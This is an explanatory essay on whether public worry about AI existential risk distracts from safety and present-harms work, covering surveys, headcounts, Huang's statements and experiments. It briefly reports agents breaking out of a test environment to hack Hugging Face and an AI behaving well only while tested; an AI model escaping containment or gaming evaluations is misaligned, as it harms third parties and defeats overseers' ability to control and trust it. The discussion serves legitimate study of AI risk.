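# Does worry about AI risk distract from the work of reducing it, and how many people do that work full time?

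## The claim that worry distracts, and what counts as AI safety work

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who work on it study how AI models behave, test them for dangerous abilities, write laws and standards, and try to forecast future developments. Some of the harms, such as fraud, discrimination and surveillance, already happen. The most serious future harm is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and they also disagree about whether worrying about it does any good. The distraction claim is that worry about AI risk takes away effort that would otherwise reduce harm from AI.

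Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Counts of the people who work full time on reducing that risk range from about a thousand to a few thousand worldwide, or at best one worker for every several tens of thousands of concerned Americans.

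The gap between the number of people who worry about AI risk and the number who work full time to reduce it is, on its own, little evidence that worry distracts from the work. Most people who fear cancer never become oncologists, but that doesn't show that fear of cancer holds back oncology. The gap is equally consistent with worried people talking instead of acting and with worried people wanting to help but not finding a job.

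### Three versions of the distraction claim

People who say that worry distracts can mean quite different things:

1. Anxiety about AI risk uses up time, money and energy that could go into reducing that same risk (the wasted-effort version).
2. Alarm frightens people away from putting money or careers into AI, including into work that would make it safer (the scared-off-investment version).
3. Talk of existential risk draws attention away from harm that AI already does (the current-harms version).

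The wasted-effort version of the claim accepts that the danger is real but objects to how people respond to it. For example, a programmer might spend two hours every evening reading forecasts of catastrophe when they could be learning to test AI models. If enough people do this, a calmer public would produce more safety work. People who make this complaint also want to reduce the risk, so anyone who takes the risk seriously should want to know whether they are right.

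Among prominent people, Jensen Huang comes closest to claiming that worry distracts. He runs Nvidia, whose chips are used to train and run the largest AI models. In September 2026 he gave an interview to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported that Huang called fears of existential threats a distraction. TechSpot (2026), in *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*, instead reported that he called the demand for new AI rules a distraction. These are separate claims, since a person could find the fear useful and the rules useless, or the reverse.

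Huang's alternative was engineering. The conversation centered on an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang saw two technical problems in the incident: how testers could isolate agents properly, and how developers could tell the software which routes to its objective were off limits. He said that most AI labs put 80% of their effort into capability, that he expected the balance to flip, and that the computing power for evaluation could grow tenfold.

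So Huang wants more safety effort and less fear, but he doesn't link the two. If labs do spend four fifths of their effort on making models more powerful, commercial rivalry would explain that even if nobody worried about AI risk. More than 1,300 lab employees made a similar point in a letter that Klein raised with him, writing that competition pushes hard against any company that would like to slow down on its own. Huang didn't accept this. He also doesn't grant the danger, as someone who really held the wasted-effort version of the claim would. That same month he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, weeks after he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

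Jensen Huang has argued more directly that alarm scares off investment that would make AI safer. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he complained that 90% of the messaging about AI was doom and pessimism. "We're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. His argument works only if alarm reduces investment and the lost investment would have made AI safer.

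Huang's later figures are hard to reconcile with both claims. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report by 董 on the Klein interview, says he put the venture capital that went into AI companies over the previous six months at $500 billion. It is hard to see how investors were frightened if they invested that much, though they might have invested even more in a calmer year. And if labs put 80% of their effort into capability and 20% into safety evaluation, the split he gave Klein, then extra money divided the same way would put four times as much into capability as into safety. Gizmodo complained that he never explained how putting more money into AI makes anyone safer.

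Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported in early May that Huang feared a shortage of software engineers if apocalyptic warnings put graduates off the profession. Technical safety teams hire from much the same graduates, so a shortage would hurt them too. But a student who avoids programming because AI will soon do it is reacting to a forecast about jobs rather than a fear of extinction. In July Huang told Axios (2026) that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger. He was concerned about slower adoption and a weaker American competitive position, which is an economic argument and only loosely a safety one.

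Huang has a clear commercial interest. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* noted that the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions governments place on it, the more chips he can sell. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Huang accuses others of self-interest too. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch, and *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reported his suspicion of AI leaders who warn of doomsday. By early October Nvidia was itself stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his word can't replace evidence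 about how alarm affects investment.

He is also less hostile to safety work than the headlines suggest. In January he conceded that pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things", as PC Gamer reported. In May he said it was important to advocate for guard rails. In September he backed outside safety auditors and said labs with no way to contain their experiments would have to shut down.

The current-harms version of the claim comes from a different political direction and peaked in 2023. On 30 May of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement in which leading scientists ranked extinction by AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and urged the world to give preventing it the same priority. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, argued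 that year that such talk drew attention away from people AI was already hurting.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published the same year by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of this reasoning. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited capacity, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention concentrates on a few issues. They concluded that making extinction a global priority takes attention and resources from work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decision-making and the effects of AI on workers. They also made an argument that doesn't depend on scarcity. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the fear is an AI that escapes human control, but those limits could get in the way of rules that promote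 transparency or prevent monopolies.

The argument that worry distracts depends largely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, on which humanity spends little because the chance is low. A reader who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in ten could accept their premises about finite budgets and reach the opposite conclusion about how to divide them. Richards and colleagues wanted existential-risk research to continue, but at a lower priority than work on present dangers.

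People still make this argument. On 30 November 2026, Marx (2026) argued in *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI*, a podcast episode with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, that the technology industry's stories of all-powerful AI, and the regulations it proposes in response, get in the way of real remedies for the harms of generative AI. Since 2023, however, present and future harms have become harder to separate. An agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems has done actual damage, and this is also a small example of the loss of control that some people fear. It would be odd to describe paying attention to such an incident as a distraction from current harms.

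### The case for worry

The opposing view is that concern about a problem comes first, and people, money and laws follow, often slowly. An engineer doesn't leave a well-paid job to work on a danger she considers trivial, and a donor doesn't fund research into it. A legislator whose voters never mention the danger will prioritize other bills. People who hold this view attribute the field's small size, despite public worry, to a lack of funding, supervisors and openings. If they are right, telling the public to calm down would remove the pressure to fix these shortages without fixing them.

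Richards and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that talk of rogue superintelligence is useful in at least one way because it draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worried that such an emotive issue might backfire. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development, and 9% opposed them. The survey can't show that fear for human survival produced that support. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents, so many may want standards for reasons unrelated to extinction.

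The letter from lab employees is a more concrete case. People alarmed enough to sign it asked for third-party auditors, among other things. Huang thinks alarmists do no social good, but he agreed with them about the auditors, so worry had at least helped bring a practical proposal to his attention.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether attention and effort are fixed. A parliament has a set number of sitting days this year, so a debate on one danger leaves less time for another. But the number of people who could be working on AI safety in five years can still change.

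### What people mean by worry

"Worry" covers at least three things in these arguments. It can be distress, such as dread, lost sleep or an inability to stop reading. It can be public attention, or how much a society talks about the risk. It can also be a considered judgement that the risk is high, which a person may hold calmly.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, is an example of the last. He puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%, and he told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). His estimate is very uncertain, and it doesn't show how anxious he feels. Attention can change without a change in either the estimate or the anxiety. Talk about where AI was heading increased sharply in September 2026 after one Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning, which could have happened without anyone revising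 an estimate.

These senses are easily confused in surveys. Quinnipiac asked people how *concerned* they were that AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026) reports the answers in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a careful review of five surveys, and then restates them as showing that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk". That follows in a weak sense, since few people are concerned about something they think impossible. But someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand may be very concerned, given the stakes, while someone who puts it at one in five may not be. A separate poll that month came closer to asking for a judgement of the risk, and about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

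The sense of "worry" that a survey measures can change its findings a good deal. In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of seven points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. The surveys took place about three months apart and offered different answer options, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, a reader who took both as measures of "worry" would get conflicting pictures of how far the parties differ.

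Evidence on the distraction claim has to match the version being tested. The wasted-effort version is mostly about the feeling of worry, so research on anxiety bears on it. The current-harms version is about attention, such as whether headlines on extinction push out headlines on surveillance. An experiment in which frightened people solve puzzles badly would not test that, and neither kind of evidence would show whether people who judge the risk to be high go on to do something about it.

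### What counts as AI safety work

In this count, AI safety work is work whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Technical safety work is research and engineering to understand AI systems, test them for danger and make them behave as intended. Non-technical safety work is policy, governance, advocacy and forecasting aimed at reducing risks from AI. Capabilities work is work whose main purpose is to make AI systems more powerful.

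Some counts are headcounts, and others use full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time for a year. A professor who spends a fifth of her working time on AI safety adds 1 to a headcount and 0.2 to an FTE count.

Most of the difficulty comes from the words "main purpose". An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is doing technical AI safety, because she makes the model behave as intended, but she is also doing capabilities work, because she makes it a much better product. Following instructions isn't always safe either, since a model that does it well will also follow a fraudster's instructions unless someone trains it to refuse. Asking the engineer about her main purpose may not settle it, because she may care about both aims and her manager may disagree. If her company employed, say, 100 people who study dangerous behaviour in models and 300 who do her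 job, it could honestly report a safety staff of either 100 or 400.

Huang's position would remove the distinction between safety work and capability work. According to 董's account, he told Klein that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that safety, alignment and evaluation are themselves part of progress in AI. Yet his claim that labs put 80% into capability depends on that distinction. He contrasted the labs with Nvidia, which he said puts 80% of its effort into verification. Verifying a chip means checking that the design works as specified, and most of that has little to do with danger to the public. By the same standard, a great deal of ordinary product testing at an AI company would count as safety work.

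The outer boundary of AI safety work is just as uncertain. Richards and colleagues list cybersecurity, privacy, biased decision-making, misuse by authoritarian governments and AI's effects on workers as "current AI safety concerns". A count based on their list would include labour economists and privacy lawyers, whom a count limited to existential risk would leave out.

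## The reasoning: when worry about a problem takes effort away from solving it

The distraction claim needs three things to be true:

1. People and institutions have a limited amount of attention.
2. Worry about AI risk uses some of it.
3. The attention that worry uses would otherwise have gone to useful work.

The first two are easy to believe, and arguments about distraction often stop there. The third is harder to establish, because an hour of dread takes no time from safety work if the worrier would otherwise have spent it watching television.

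### Is attention limited?

Psychologists call the first premise the "finite pool of worry", the idea that concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. They have tested it mostly on climate change, and COVID-19 provided a very strong test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, asked 1,858 UK residents the same questions in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

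People did talk about climate change much less, though their concern barely changed. In the same team's collection of about 124 million UK tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it began. According to *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a literature review by Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), Sisco and colleagues found much the same across several countries and proposed separating a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry.

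Other results in that review suggest the opposite. Recessions seem to have reduced concern about climate in Britain and the United States, and Europeans supported climate policy less when researchers mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out a rival hypothesis, that worry about one risk makes people more concerned about others.

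The first premise therefore seems well supported for headlines and parliamentary time, but doubtful for how much people care. Concern about climate change may be unusually stable, though. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. Concern about AI is newer and may be less stable.

### Does worry use it up?

Worry takes up mental capacity in people who are prone to it. For *Restriction of working memory capacity during worry* (2008), researchers asked people to press keys in a random order, which takes concentration, while thinking about either a current worry or something pleasant in their own lives. High worriers had less capacity to spare while worrying than while thinking about the pleasant topic, but low worriers showed no such difference. This finding applies to the time someone spends actually worrying, and doesn't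 show how much of a week that is.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni is more concerned with the time people spend worrying. In *Socially acceptable anxiety is still anxiety*, he puts arguing about when superintelligent machines will arrive in the same category as using an online map to simulate nuclear strikes on one's own family. That probably describes many people, but some arguments about timelines are part of the work. Researchers need forecasts to choose their projects, because a plan that needs ten years is a poor choice if dangerous systems are three years away.

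Calmly judging that the risk is high takes almost no attention. One participant in the online forum discussion *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?* thought that aligning AI with human values was probably impossible in theory. He took this as a reason not to worry, but still saw a point in working on the problem, since that could make extinction less likely.

### Illustration: a million worried people

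Suppose a million people each worry about AI for ten minutes a day. Over a year, that is 61 hours per person, or about 61 million hours in total. At 2,000 hours per full-time worker, this equals some 30,000 full-time equivalents (FTE). One estimate puts the whole AI safety field at 1,100 FTE, so the worriers appear to be using up the field's labour many times over.

Almost none of this time would have gone to AI safety work if people had been calm, because most of the million have other jobs and no training in the subject. Many worry in the shower or in traffic, where they couldn't have done research anyway. Their separate ten-minute periods also can't be combined into full-time jobs, because a person can't design an experiment or draft a standard in ten minutes.

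Even if one worrier in a thousand would have spent the time on safety work, and been as productive per hour as a full-time researcher, the loss would be 30 FTE. The true figure is probably much lower. Worry takes more from safety work when the person worrying already works in the field or is about to join it. A safety researcher who lost ten minutes of working time a day to worry would lose 3% of her working year.

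### Where would the effort have gone?

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms depends on whether the people and money behind that talk would move to problems like biased algorithms and surveillance if it stopped.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics (the field that studies present harms such as bias) seem to work mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They labelled authors by whether their papers used the vocabulary of AI safety, AI ethics or both, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group. Papers in one field also rarely discuss the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers, minus a handful without full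 text, and classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. Only 32 papers were classed as attempts to discredit it.

Co-authorship shows who works together now, but it tells us little about what a student choosing a thesis topic would do if one of the fields became less glamorous. The fields also aren't fully separate, since about half of authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data had used the vocabulary of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an ongoing struggle over scarce attention and funding, which can happen between people who never cite each other.

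### Alexander's test cases

Money is the subject of the best-known reply to the distraction claim. In July 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that people should recognise the costs AI was already imposing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", a line that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu on the ground that public interest in AI is limited. Alexander answered them in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

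He asked why nobody reasons this way about anything else. Nobody says we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Nobody makes the same argument about Republican obstruction in Congress and COVID variants in poor countries, pharmaceutical lobbying and fossil-fuel lobbying, or racism against Black Americans and racism against Uighurs. The other two of his six examples, like the AI argument, compare a large speculative danger with a smaller present one: nuclear war with the civil war in Ethiopia, and pandemic preparedness with people dying of pneumonia today. He thought these sounded just as odd. He added a seventh example, which set sports and fashion against climate change, and found even that argument rare.

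Alexander explained the pattern with terms from economics. Two concerns can be complements, where more of one creates demand for the other, as with the two kinds of police abuse. They can be substitutes, where more of one reduces demand for the other. They can also be unrelated, where neither affects the other. He joked that Acemoglu could be right only if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two substitutes in the intellectual universe.

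Alexander conceded that the argument works better for money. An agency with a disability budget does have to choose between researching cures and supporting disabled people now. But in 2021 the money for long-term AI safety came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to protect humanity's future. If the fund dropped AI, Alexander expected it to turn to nuclear war or pandemics, while Musk might turn to an unrelated engineering project. In his view, neither would give the money to research on algorithmic bias.

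His readers raised some good objections. Several pointed out that people do say these things. In early 2020, for example, commentators told the public to worry about flu instead of the new virus. Another reader noted that some forums are close to zero-sum. The Senate can't spend the same minute debating two bills, although philosophy students talking late at night can worry about everything. A third suggested that the trade-off appears once a topic takes up a large share of attention. AI risk didn't take up that much in 2021, but it has come much closer since.

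Several readers said that superintelligence sounds like science fiction, so people who talk about it may make every concern about AI look silly. This objection doesn't depend on worry taking time or money from other work. It was a serious point in 2021, but it is weaker now that most Americans tell pollsters they share the concern.

Another reader argued that fixing today's problems will teach people how to fix later ones, but that working on later problems may not help with today's. Alexander partly agreed in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, because he also saw the two kinds of work as complementary. But he didn't want to wait for the later problems. Researchers can build toy versions of them now, and he cited an AI that recognised when it was being tested, behaved well during the test and misbehaved again afterwards. He would rather study that behaviour in a laboratory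 than in a system that could fight back.

Alexander's strongest point, the one about donors, holds up least well today, because AI companies and governments now pay for a good deal of safety work. A company can assign the same safety team to fraud or to loss of control, and a government institute can test for either, so the two problems compete directly within these organizations. Acemoglu no longer fits neatly on one side of the debate. He told Fortune (2026) in August that people who still think AI just strings plausible words together have their heads in the sand, though he won't assume that everything will turn out fine.

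### The missing causal steps

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), is the most careful academic treatment of the claim. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he isn't neutral. The paper uses critics' statements in the press to reconstruct the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

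Investment certainly rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The missing step is the cause, because the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Even if fear had brought in the money, some of it could have gone to fixing present harms. (Jensen Huang says the opposite, that alarm scares investors away. He and these critics can't both be right about the net effect.)

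Executives are prominent in the debate too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to the power and money executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. For example, Google's chief executive told employees that biased pictures from its Gemini model were unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be strange for a company that wanted to advertise the danger.

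The paper's main example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In September 2024 he signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. If talk of extinction controlled legislation, we would expect him to have done the reverse.

A defender of the distraction claim still has several replies, the easiest of which is to make a weaker claim. Swoboda and colleagues grant that these effects could cause *some* distraction, and that some choices involve a trade-off. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data helps with present harms but may do nothing against an AI that escapes control.

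A better reply is that much of their evidence doesn't show whether talk of extinction reduced interest in present harms. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction rose. But ChatGPT drew attention to everything about AI, and interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Ruling that out would require a comparison with places or periods where there was less debate about extinction.

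Someone who defends the claim that worry is a distraction can also apply it to institutions rather than the public. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical issues that some of the most influential international initiatives focus on. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but answer that international meetings naturally take up global problems. That explains the agenda but doesn't show that it drew no attention away from documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the question contested and notes that findings about individuals don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

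Distraction might even happen inside safety work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of looking for vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs, and so underestimating harm that builds up over months of use. A tester who finds no unacceptable answer in a sample may wrongly conclude that the system is safe for someone who talks to it every day. This kind of distraction could happen without any of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues examined. One could check for it by counting how many safety evaluations follow users over time.

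Richards and colleagues consider extinction unlikely, which is a separate reason to put present harms first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that such doubts may also strengthen the case for spending on poverty or global health. This is a claim about priorities, and it could be correct even if worry had never diverted any money or press coverage.

### When present harms feed the larger risk

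The trade-off shrinks if work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that it often would. They rely on the idea of a risk factor, which may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or weakens the response to it. The standard example is war between great powers, which could push countries towards nuclear or biological weapons.

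They trace several routes from existing AI to such dangers. Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods make it harder for a country to agree on a pandemic response. AI surveillance makes it easier to sustain a permanent dictatorship, which their definition counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. An AI arms race between states raises the chance of nuclear war and rewards developers who skip safety precautions, a habit that could persist until someone builds a far more powerful system.

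These pathways are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much each adds to the risk. Work against disinformation or cyberattacks could plausibly serve both goals. It is harder to see how a biased hiring tool could contribute to human extinction, and someone who fixes the tool should do it for the sake of the applicants. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also observe that, conversely, urgent problems such as COVID-19 can distract from slower and larger ones.

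### Illustration: an anxious field

Worry would do the most damage among people who already work on reducing AI risk. If anxiety reduced the output of a field of 1,100 FTE by a tenth, the field would lose the equivalent of 110 full-time workers. The tenth is invented for illustration. Adding 110 people working at full productivity would make up the loss.

To increase the field's total output, worry must bring in more full-time workers than the size of the field multiplied by the share of output that worry destroys. If worry reduces everyone's output by a tenth, including the newcomers', the field needs about 122 newcomers to break even. If a million people worry, only one in roughly 8,200 has to join the field.

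Only people who wouldn't have joined the field without the worry count as a gain, and anyone it drives out must be subtracted. New staff are rarely as productive in their first year as experienced staff, and they take up supervisors' time. Worry also takes up effort every year, so the field has to keep its recruits or replace them to offset that loss. Hiring data can show whether people who want to join are hired.

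### What the evidence would have to show

Worry reduces the total work done on AI safety only if worried people do less of it than equally capable people who think the risk is just as high but feel calmer about it. That loss would also have to exceed the work of everyone whom worry brought into the field. A single survey couldn't establish this, because what people learn in the field may make them worry more. Researchers would have to follow the same people over several years.

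The argument that warnings about AI risk scare off useful investment requires evidence that they reduced spending or recruitment below what it would otherwise have been, and that the lost money or staff would have made AI safer on balance. A fall in total AI investment wouldn't be enough to show this.

To support the current-harms version, someone would have to show that present harms would have received more money, press coverage or legislative time without the talk of extinction, and that work on them suffered. Surveys of what individuals care about can't settle that. The strongest evidence would come from a fixed budget, such as a grant programme that cut funding for research on discrimination or fraud to pay for research on extinction.

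## Survey experiments: do warnings about AI catastrophe push out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomised experiments with 10,800 people. They tested the current-harms version of the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Because the researchers decided who read about extinction, the experiments can show whether it has this effect on individual readers, which trends over time can't.

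### The headline experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

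Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about current harms such as bias, and the third's about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The February survey asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

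The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P is corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
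| Existential risk: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Current harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Current harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Current harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Current harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
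| Current harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Current harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Current harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

If the extinction headlines distracted people from current harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven changes were increases, although only the February one is clearly more than noise. The adjusted values matter because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

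The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, the largest change in the table, which just misses the threshold after adjustment. It didn't recur in June, and the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about current harms, while the June participants rated every statement. Either difference might explain the discrepancy. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and everyone answered the same questions, but the May result remains unexplained.

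The impact scale is also hard to interpret. Participants in June rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of current harms. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, got a different result when they asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential scenarios were less likely than economic or ethical ones, but considerably more damaging. Few people probably think civilizational collapse would matter about as much as a biased algorithm, so perhaps Hoes and Gilardi's participants understood "significant" in different ways, or gave nearly everything a high score.

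The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much displacement could have gone undetected. On the ten-point capability scale in June, extinction headlines raised the rating of existential risk by 0.31 points. The P value for current harms on the same scale implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to +0.4 points for the effect on their rating. It is therefore very unlikely that the rating of current harms fell by as much as the rating of existential risk rose, but a fall about a third that size would still fit the data.

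Participants also rated AI as much more capable of causing current harms than of causing a catastrophe, and much more likely to do so. People who had just read about extinction still rated current harms higher on both measures.

In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes described the result more cautiously than her paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was less cautious, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But it made a fair point that any bias Hoes had probably ran against her result, since she had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

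If the two concerns reinforce each other, people who fear extinction have a reason to campaign on current harms too. Trippenbach (2025) recommends roughly this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that mobilising people around everyday concerns creates "policy demand" for measures against AI risks more broadly.

### From a reader's concern to a regulator's agenda

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said about AI just after reading five headlines. The effect may fade by the following week, or it may build up in someone who reads such headlines for years.

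A rating scale also lets people raise one concern without lowering another. Someone who becomes more worried about extinction can still rate discrimination nine out of ten. Rankings force people to choose, and Hoes and Gilardi collected some in their first two experiments. They also asked whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action. But their published test of the distraction claim is based on the ratings.

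Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing. Comparing extinction headlines with no headlines shows whether reading about extinction makes people care less about current harms, but not what happens when a newspaper's front page carries a story about extinction instead of one about, say, facial recognition. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about current harms would come closer to showing that.

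*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the September 2026 review, counts the experiments only against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis", because newspapers, funders, regulators and researchers could all shift their effort towards extinction risk even if the public's concern about current harms did not change. The review also suggests that distraction might work through language that describes AI as a being with a mind of its own, which could make imagined catastrophes vivid, but it says researchers have yet to establish whether such language has this effect.

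### Do warnings change experts' minds?

People who work on AI have more influence over where research effort goes than most Prolific participants do. A warning is unlikely to distract them if it doesn't affect what they think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included a small reading experiment in a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

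The survey software randomly gave each expert one of four short texts:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future.
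- A *WIRED* article by Will Knight about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI and served as the baseline.

Before and after reading the texts, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no text produced a significant shift. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *WIRED* article drew similar responses. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

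Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so only a large change of opinion would have been detectable.
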